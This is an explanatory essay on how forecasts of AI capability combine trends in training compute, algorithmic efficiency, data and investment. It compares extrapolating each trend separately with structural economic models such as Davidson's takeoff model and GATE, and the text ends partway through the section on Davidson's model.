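# Interactions among compute, algorithms, data and investment in forecasts of AI capability

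## The four trends and how a forecast combines them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will reach a given level. Many start from four quantities that have grown fast for years: the computing used to train a model, the efficiency of the algorithms, the supply of training data, and the money developers spend. The forecaster projects each one from its past trend, multiplies the results, and uses the product to estimate a capability or a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call such forecasts compute-centric models in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They add that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which forecasters could use to calibrate their methods.

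The four quantities also affect one another. Money buys chips, better models bring in money, and researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Some economists represent these effects in a structural model, a set of equations for how each quantity is produced from the others. Another option is cross-impact analysis, a family of methods from the 1960s that mathematically combine experts' judgments of how each event or trend would change the others. Whether either approach would improve on projecting each trend separately depends on what those separate projections leave out.

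### The inputs and their growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their main training and from giving them more computing at the time of use. A forecast that counts only training compute misses the gains from computing at the time of use.

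Investment here means what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given performance. If a new model matches an old one's test scores with a tenth of the training compute, efficiency has risen tenfold. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from, including output from other models.

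Growth rates are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The rates below for compute, cost and chips come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026. The rate for data comes from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, and the rate for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | OOM per year |
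|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× | 0.7 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7× | 0.43 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |

The last row is much less certain than the rest. It is one researcher's best guess, which the researcher warns might change from one day to the next. An older, more formal estimate is lower. In a 2024 study reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured the reduction more directly, by comparing pairs of models with equal scores and unequal compute. The yearly reductions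 ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median near 10×, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it as the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. That remainder also includes gains from better data. Epoch AI's essay attributes a large share of the measured gains, perhaps most of them, to data quality. The measured trends in algorithms and data therefore overlap, whether or not one influences the other.

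### Adding the rates

Training compute equals spending multiplied by the operations that a dollar buys. Effective compute equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it expresses how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Because both are products, the growth rates of their factors add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). Spending currently adds 0.54 OOM a year to training compute, and cheaper operations add 0.17. The total of 0.71 agrees with the 0.7 that Epoch AI measures for training compute itself.

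If compute grows by 0.65 OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.5, effective compute grows by 1.15 OOM a year. Over four years that is 4.6 OOM, a factor of about 40,000. Compute contributes 2.6 OOM (a factor of 400) and algorithms 2 OOM (a factor of 100). The growth rate assumed for algorithms is cautious. With the table's 10× a year, the four-year total would be 6.6 OOM, and across the 80% interval it would range from 3.8 to 9.4 OOM.

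Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind did the same calculation in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They multiplied 1.5× a year for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11.25×, which they rounded down to one order of magnitude a year. They also point out that the uncertainties of the three factors compound.

Data has no term in this product. The forecaster simply assumes that there will be enough of it to put the compute to use.

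Forecasters rely on scaling laws to estimate performance from effective compute. A scaling law is a pattern, fitted to many training runs, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, and with them its training compute. Developers can use it to predict the error of a large run from a series of small ones. But forecasters can't tell from a lower prediction error which jobs the model can do, so they need a different measure for that.

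The most popular measure of capability at present is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in 2025. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then runs the AI on all of them and fits a curve for its chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the AI can run unattended, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months; METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023.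 Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the strongest recent models are hard to measure.

Adding the rates also can't show whether the separate trends are compatible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that training compute will grow 4–5× a year while the total stock of leading AI chips grows only 2.3×. According to the report, this is possible for now because a single leading training run uses only about 2.5% of the stock. That leaves 1.6 orders of magnitude of room, and the gap between the two trends grows by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. After five or six years, one training run would need every such chip in the world, unless developers made the runs much longer. Projections that extend far enough ahead therefore need a limit somewhere, and two well-known older models included one.

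### Biological Anchors and the Direct Approach

Ajeya Cotra published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020, while at the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. The estimate was a range based on biology, from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all of evolution. Cotra then projected the price of compute, the willingness to spend on it, and algorithmic efficiency. The forecast is the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the requirement in a given year. That probability was about 46% for 2050. Cotra's own median date was also 2050, which Cotra changed to 2040 in a 2022 update.

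Cotra's projections are mostly separate, except that GDP limits spending on AI. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra has spending on the largest training run reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. Hardware prices and algorithms have their own limits. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that once these limits are reached, after about 45 to 50 years, only GDP growth still raises the forecast. The model doesn't include any effect of AI on the economy or of more compute on algorithms.

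Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, judges that Cotra's forecast was fairly close on spending and the price of compute. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by about 30% a year but which grew by about 200% a year in Epoch AI's figures. Correcting that one number would have brought the forecast very near to current expectations.

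I think Cotra mostly just needed a better rate and interactions were largely irrelevant, but the source of the bad rate complicates that conclusion.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years. Cotra then used judgment to lower that rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, so the rate measured there did not carry over to other levels of capability.

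Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in 2023, bases the compute requirement on a scaling law instead of biology. The requirement is roughly the compute at which an AI model could write something as long as a scientific paper that a human judge couldn't reliably tell from an expert's work. The Direct Approach compares this with effective compute, which is investment, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency multiplied together as above. It runs the projection many times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain quantity from that quantity's own distribution. The forecast for a year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement.

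Here too, spending slows as it nears a ceiling of between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product (an 80% interval). In the model, owners also replace chips sooner when chips improve faster, about every three years if performance grows 30% a year and every twelve if it doesn't grow. Chips replaced sooner perform fewer operations per dollar of purchase price, which partly offsets the gains from rapid hardware progress. But no run has AI raising world output or a shortage of compute slowing algorithmic progress, and a run with fast spending growth is no more likely to have fast algorithmic progress.

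Epoch AI calls the model fundamentally extrapolative. It adds that such models could give wider distributions than models that explicitly represent economic processes, and can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

### What happens when the inputs change

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can help test how sensitive these models are to their inputs. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, and some of the questions matched inputs to the two models. In 2023 Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put the participants' answers into the Direct Approach model without changing the rest of the model.

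The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs at the time and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%. Several inputs changed together, but the growth of spending mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. At middle values from each range, spending grows about 0.16 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year faster with Epoch AI's inputs, which adds up to a gap of more than 3 OOM after twenty years.

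The same exercise with Cotra's model moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did, and this outweighed the faster algorithmic progress they expected (on a narrower task, image classification).

The superforecasters badly underestimated growth in spending. Training costs have been rising by 3.5× a year, or 250% growth, which is far above even Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI raised its guesses for spending and algorithms in October 2023, and the model's published median was later 2029. A forecaster with limited time should probably focus on the growth rates first.

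Still, the tournament teams thought the inputs affected one another. The written reasons Hadshar collected include predictions that investment in development will grow as AI creates more value, that efficiency will matter more as models approach the limits of available compute, and that algorithmic improvements will offset the cost of larger models. The Direct Approach model accepted only a range for each input, so this reasoning could affect it only by making those numbers somewhat higher or lower.

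### Three meanings of interaction

People who say that the trends interact may mean any of three things, and these do different things to a forecast.

Forecasters who say the trends interact may mean that the uncertainties are correlated, so that an error about one trend makes an error about another more likely. For example, a collapse in AI funding would reduce both chip purchases and the hiring of researchers, so compute and algorithms would both improve more slowly than expected. Suppose each has an even chance of a slow decade. The chance that both are slow is one in four if they are independent, but one in two if they always move together. This correlation makes extreme outcomes more likely but barely changes the middle of the forecast. Errors can also be negatively correlated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate algorithmic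 progress as the gain in capability that compute does not explain. Someone who overestimates past compute growth will therefore underestimate algorithmic progress, and the two errors partly cancel when the trends are added together.

Or they may mean that one trend causes change in another. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that algorithmic innovation depends on growing compute, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If that is right, a slowdown in chip purchases would lower a forecast both by reducing training compute and by slowing algorithmic progress. This dependence shifts the middle of the forecast as well as its spread.

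In the remaining sense of interaction, the effect of one input on capability depends on the level of another. Language models once used a design called the LSTM, which the transformer replaced. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the two at different scales. According to Epoch AI's figures from that paper, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP. The efficiency gain was therefore about four times as large with thirty times the compute. Even if neither trend influences the other, a forecast that multiplies them together can be wrong because it treats algorithmic efficiency as one number that holds at every scale.

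Extrapolating each trend separately includes no term for any of these interactions, but the measured trends already reflect some of their effects. Algorithmic efficiency grew at its measured rate while training compute was growing fivefold a year, so that rate already includes whatever compute contributed to it. The projection stays sound as long as the trends keep moving together as they have. It goes wrong when one trend changes and the projection still extends the others at their old rates. The remaining questions are which of the three kinds of interaction separate extrapolation leaves out, and whether the omission is large enough to matter beside an uncertainty of 2× to 50× a year in a single input.

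## The case for extrapolating each trend separately

Forecasters can accept that the trends affect one another and still project each one separately. The case for doing so has four premises. Past growth rates already include the effects of those interactions. When trends have risen together, forecasters can't tell from that alone which caused which. Each link in a model adds a parameter that someone has to guess. Simple forecasting methods also have a good record against elaborate ones.

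### What a growth rate already includes

Suppose that part of algorithmic progress comes from having more compute. In the simplest form,

growth of algorithmic efficiency = s + k × growth of training compute,

where s is the progress researchers would make with constant compute and k is the strength of the link. At current rates, algorithmic efficiency grows by about 1.0 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and training compute by 0.7. If there is no link, k is 0 and s is 1.0. If k is 1, then s is 0.3. Either way, a forecaster who simply extends the 1.0 gets the right answer for as long as compute keeps growing by 0.7. A forecaster who took the measured 1.0 and then added a bonus for growing compute would count compute's contribution twice.

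Similarly, training costs grew 3.5× a year while better models were bringing in revenue and attracting investors, so that rate already includes whatever effect that revenue and investment had on spending.

Extrapolation assumes that the causes that shaped the past will continue, as Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) state in *Forecasting Principles*, an encyclopedia entry on which forecasting methods have worked. They warn that errors can be large when this assumption is wrong, and they advise extrapolating a trend only when it agrees with what experts in the subject expect.

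Past growth rates already reflect the interactions among these trends, but only at their past strength. If AI systems took over a much larger share of AI research, capability would have a stronger effect on algorithmic progress, and a forecast based on the past rate would be too low.

### Two lines that rise together

If compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by 1.0, both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and every tenfold rise in compute comes with a 27-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency. A regression of one on the other would fit perfectly, but at least four causal explanations would fit equally well.

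- Compute drives algorithms, because researchers need chips to test ideas.
- Algorithms drive compute, because better methods make models worth more and the revenue buys chips.
- Money drives both, because investors pay for chips and for researchers.
- Neither affects the other, and each grows for its own reasons.

Ten more years of the same growth would not help distinguish the four explanations, because all of them predict it. A break in one trend with an outside cause could. If a war closed a chip factory and compute growth halved, algorithmic progress would also slow under the first explanation but continue under the last. AI has had few such breaks. Measuring algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain also links the two series by construction.

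According to Green and colleagues, regression works when there are few variables, many reliable observations, and causes that vary independently. With non-experimental data, they put the limit at three or four variables, even in a very large sample. A good statistical fit is weak evidence that a model is sound. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a 1983 exercise in which Peach and Webb built econometric models from randomly chosen economic series. These models fit about as well as established models in the economics literature.

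Even inside access to a company doesn't necessarily show how strongly one trend affects another. In autumn 2026 METR studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't use it to set the strength of a link.

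### The price of an added link

Compute, algorithms, data and investment can affect one another through twelve one-way links. A forecaster who models these interactions has to estimate the strength of each link and, for many links, a delay as well, since money spent on a chip factory takes years to produce chips. Extrapolating each trend separately requires only four growth rates.

Errors can also compound when links form a loop. If each extra unit of compute growth adds k units to algorithmic growth, and each extra unit of algorithmic growth adds m units back to compute growth, then an outside push to compute growth is multiplied by 1/(1 − km). The push doubles when km is 0.5 and grows fivefold when km is 0.8. When km is 1, there is no steady growth rate. A forecaster who guesses 0.8 when the true value is 0.5 overstates the effect of the push by a factor of 2.5 and cannot detect the mistake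 from the parallel trends.

This is probably the weakest of the four premises. Leaving out a link is also a guess, that its strength is zero. A modeller can choose s so that the equation reproduces past growth whatever the value of k. If compute stays on its old path, such a model gives the same forecast as separate extrapolation, so the extra parameter does no harm. Once compute leaves that path, zero may be a worse guess than a rough positive number. The premise is a stronger objection to models with strong feedback, which can produce an acceleration even if nothing outside them changes.

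### Extrapolating the outcome itself

The simplest forecast ignores the inputs and extrapolates a measure of capability. METR's time horizon is the leading example. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*.

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by Kwa, West and colleagues, combined two existing collections of research and software problems with a new set of short tasks. All had clear success criteria that a program could check. For most tasks, METR sets the human time at the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. It then plots each model's horizon against its release date. An exponential curve fitted the models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line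 or a hyperbola. The curve has a doubling time of seven months, or 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, and includes no term for compute, algorithms, data or investment.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, made a public forecast based on this trend in January 2026. The best model measured so far, Claude Opus 4.5, then had a horizon of about five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up and guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative.

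On 20 November, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found fast gains in the skills that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them. The new task suite includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

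The table starts from five hours in late 2025 and projects one year ahead.

| Basis | Growth per year | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (2019–2025) | 3.3× | about 16 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9× | about 34 hours |
| Reported | about 8× | about 40 hours (one working week) |

So extrapolating the recent trend worked well, while extrapolating the longer one gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 2.4. A forecaster in January 2026 could not have chosen between them from the curve alone and would have needed some view of why progress had sped up. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward the successes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review story, credits it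 with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Measurement error affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes every figure in the table. The estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models approached the top of the old task suite. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

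AI time horizons can double at a constant rate even if progress isn't constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons may have risen quickly through that first range without the models improving much. This can't explain the rise from 5 to 40 hours, which is well above that range.

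The other limit is that the time-horizon curve covers only tasks with checkable answers, so a forecaster who extends it needs a separate argument about other kinds of work. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

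### Extrapolating and then checking the inputs

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) extrapolates each input separately, without equations linking them. It examines how and why each has grown, and assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. It then considers what continued growth in compute would require from investment, data, hardware and energy.

If training compute keeps growing 4–5× a year, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The clusters that train them would cost around $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power. AI companies' revenue was tripling every year and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, so investors could plausibly pay for the clusters. Human-written text might run short, but the authors expect synthetic data and non-text data, such as images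 and video, to fill the gap. They find no compelling reason for any of the trends to stop before 2030.

The report extrapolates each trend separately but still considers how they interact. It argues that the capabilities it predicts would be worth a lot of money, which makes continued investment likely. A structural model would express this feedback as an equation, but the report uses it as a reason to expect the existing trend to continue. It also treats algorithms as closely paired with compute, so that growth in compute brings algorithmic progress with it. It calls this a key uncertainty and notes that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck.

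This kind of check works well for hard limits, such as training runs that would outgrow the world's stock of chips, but it is much less useful for partial ones. A forecaster who finds that power is sufficient until 2030 still doesn't know how much a 30% shortfall would slow everything else. The paper lists three causes of a break in the trends as most credible: a change in how society coordinates AI development, through investor sentiment or tight regulation; shortages of chips or energy; and substantial automation of AI research. Any of these would probably change several trends at once, which would make their separate projections wrong at the same time.

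### The record of simple methods

Too few AI forecasts have resolved to test these methods directly, as Sarma and colleagues note, so the evidence on accuracy comes from other fields. Green and Armstrong's review, the usual starting point, covers 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate or about equally accurate in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong spent more than two years asking colleagues for studies in which complexity had helped, and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured it.

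Their definition of complexity is unusual, however. They call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. Users must be able to understand four things: how the method works, how it represents earlier knowledge, how its parts relate to one another and how the forecast bears on a decision. Breaking a problem into parts and multiplying the results counts as simple, although they warn that the errors may multiply too. By this standard the usual AI forecast is simple, but it might still be simple if it included two or three links between trends that a reader could follow. The 27% penalty applies to methods that users can't understand, so it is little evidence about the effect of including interactions.

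Two of the results they cite are more relevant to the question. By 1985, Armstrong had found five studies comparing separate equations with simultaneous ones, in which each variable helps determine the others. The simultaneous equations were not more accurate in any of the five, although economists had long expected them to forecast better. In a 2011 study of air passenger traffic, Fildes, Wei and Ismail compared ten complex econometric models with exponential smoothing, which projects a series from its own past and gives recent values more weight. Over one to three years, smoothing had errors about 11% smaller than those of the average complex model, even though the econometric models used more information.

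Three years is short compared with the decades that some AI forecasts cover. The large forecasting competitions that the review relies on covered forecasts of up to 18 months for monthly series and up to six years for yearly ones, and many of its other comparisons concern things like product sales, television audiences and elections. Its closest evidence on technology comes from work on how innovations spread among buyers, where complicated growth curves did no better than simple extrapolation. It has no comparison of forecasts of a technology's performance over a decade. Green and Armstrong call their own assessments crude because the definition of simplicity varied from study to study. The review is decent evidence that forecasters should start with a simple method and add to it only when the addition is justified, but it is quite weak evidence about long-range forecasts of AI.

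### A case where links helped

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, found the opposite over a longer period. They studied whether a field of technology grows faster when the fields it draws on grow faster. They used nearly ten million US patents from 1836 to 2017, sorted into about 650 fields, with some 91 million citations between the patents. They weighted the link from one field to another by the share of the first field's citations that go to the second, so a 20% share gives a weight of 0.2.

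In their model, new knowledge in a field depends on research effort there and on the stock of knowledge in every field it cites. Over the long run this gives

growth of a field = a + β × weighted average growth of the fields it cites,

where a reflects the field's own research effort, β is the overall strength of the network, and the average includes the field's citations to itself. For periods of one to ten years, the estimates of β ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. At β = 0 each field would grow entirely on its own, and above 1 growth would explode.

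The authors fitted the model to data from 1947 to 2002 and used it to predict the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. The competitor was ARIMA, a standard family of statistical models that here predicted each field from its own history. For each forecast they took the error as a percentage of the true number and subtracted the network model's error from ARIMA's. The average gain was 28 percentage points when the network model received the actual future growth of neighbouring fields, and 20 points when it received no future information. (These are differences between percentage errors, so they don't compare directly with Green and Armstrong's 27%.)

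Only the 20-point result resembles real forecasting, and there the network model did significantly better in 41% of fields and significantly worse in 18%. How much of this gain came from the links is unclear. If citation shares never changed, the full formula would return each field's own average past growth, which is what a simple trend gives. The advantage must therefore come partly from changes in the shares, or from details such as where the calculation was cut off and how well ARIMA performed.

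The 28-point result is better evidence that neighbours' growth helps predict a field's own growth. In a further test, randomly rewiring the citation links 1,000 times reduced the correlation between the two to around zero. But a shared cause, such as new demand for a whole group of related products, could make neighbouring fields grow together without either one driving the other. The problem of parallel trends therefore remains, though it matters less for prediction.

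Most importantly, Pichler and colleagues had data on their links. They took the weights from citations and estimated β for one-year growth from 43,651 observations. AI forecasters have four trends, around fifteen years of good data, and no comparable count of how much algorithmic progress draws on compute. The study is a good argument for including measured interactions, but it gives much less support to including guessed ones.

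### If the trends stop moving together

Separate extrapolation therefore works only if the trends keep moving together as they did before. Suppose a chip shortage halves the growth of training compute, from 0.7 to 0.35 OOM a year. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, it still adds 1 OOM a year, and effective compute grows by 5.4 OOM over four years. If algorithmic progress comes entirely from growing compute, it halves too, and effective compute grows by only 3.4 OOM. The two assumptions fit the past equally well, but their forecasts now differ by a factor of 100. Economists have modelled this kind of slowdown, and their results depend heavily on which assumption they use.

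Even so, the gap of 2 orders of magnitude is smaller than the uncertainty in the algorithmic trend, whose 80% interval spans 5.6 orders of magnitude over the same four years. While the condition holds, measuring that rate better would probably improve a forecast more than adding any set of links between the trends.

The case for extrapolating each trend separately shows signs that it may not hold for long. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to change the pace of its own development, and extrapolating from 2024 rates would miss that change. Green and colleagues recommend causal methods when forecasters expect the future to differ substantially from the past and already know well how the variables affect one another. Parallel trends can't show how the variables affect one another, so that knowledge has to come from economic theory, experiments or expert judgments, and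 the accuracy of those judgments needs separate testing.

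## The case for deriving the interactions from economic models

Forecasters who only extend past growth rates can't work out what would happen if a chip shortage slowed research, or if AI systems took over much of it. Some modellers therefore build structural models, in which the interactions follow from equations borrowed from growth economics. Economists in that field have long studied how research spending leads to better technology.

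Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built an influential early model of this kind for *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI followed with *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in 2025. The AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025 and has updated it since. All three models include interactions, so the claim that AI forecasts treat the trends as independent is wrong about them, though it describes Biological Anchors and the Direct Approach fairly well.

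### The ideas equation

Each model uses a version of the ideas equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research input, which combines researchers, AI systems that do research, and computing for experiments. Then

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ.

The left side is how fast efficiency improves, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how well research scales up. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the research input only doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances.

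Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A = θ × R^λ / A^β.

More research input raises growth, and past progress lowers it. The growth rate can stay constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A. In this steady state,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R.

Davidson estimated from past spending and progress that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brought about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. That is equivalent to the equation above with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. The return was much higher for chips, at about five doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of spending.

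With Davidson's values, a one-off doubling of research input at first doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate then gradually returns to its old level as ideas get harder to find, leaving efficiency about 2.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

The equation also shows what determines k, the strength of the link from compute growth to algorithmic growth. If a 1% increase in either research compute or the number of researchers raises R by 0.5%, then k is half of λ/β. If research compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and the number of researchers by 50% (0.18 OOM), a λ/β of 1.25 implies that algorithmic efficiency grows by about 0.55 OOM a year. Epoch AI's recent estimate is 1.0 OOM a year, which would need a λ/β of about 2.3. A forecaster who accepts that estimate should also accept that research is more productive than Davidson thought,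 or that something else, such as better data, produced part of the gain. A forecast that uses four separate growth rates doesn't allow this consistency check.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. With a fixed stock of chips, the equation becomes

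growth of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if they are equal, growth is steady. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, for example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. Some researchers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion because it needs no additional chips.

If λ is smaller than β, growth fades unless the stock of chips also grows. If the stock does grow and λ is half of β, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows as fast as the stock, twice as fast as it would if better algorithms did not help with research.

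So whether there is an explosion depends on whether λ/β is above 1. Davidson's figure is 1.25, but it relies on an estimate of past spending growth that Davidson calls shaky. If the true ratio were 0.25 lower, there would be no explosion.

### How easily one input replaces another

Research also needs experiments, and a million AI researchers may achieve little if they have no chips to run experiments on. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another in producing a given output. Formally, it is the percentage by which a producer who minimises costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Modellers usually include it through a production function in which the elasticity is constant. With equal weights,

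R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ).

Here L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is research compute. In the table, both inputs start at 1 and only labour increases.

| Elasticity σ | Research input with 10× the labour | With 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |

Economists call two inputs complements if the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, and substitutes if it is above 1. The evidence hasn't settled which of these labour and compute are in AI research. If they are complements, the loop in which AI labour improves algorithms will eventually stall unless the stock of chips keeps growing. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, adding labour without adding compute can never more than double research input, because compute becomes the bottleneck.

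### What each model computes

The models differ in which quantities they compute and which their authors supply as inputs.

| Quantity | Davidson | *GATE* | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | computed | computed | computed |
| Chip performance per dollar | computed | computed | input, as part of compute |
| Spending on AI | input growth rates, plus the effect of GDP | computed | input, as part of compute |
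| World output | computed | computed | left out |
| Human researchers | input | part of research spending | input |
| Compute needed for full automation | input | input | estimated from coding trends (for coding only) |
| Data | left out | left out | assumed to keep pace with algorithms |

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson wanted to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, 20% automation needs a training run of 10^32 FLOP and full automation needs one of 10^36. Davidson calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and the model computes how fast the largest training run crosses it. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical guide,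 the model takes the paths of labour and general productivity as inputs.

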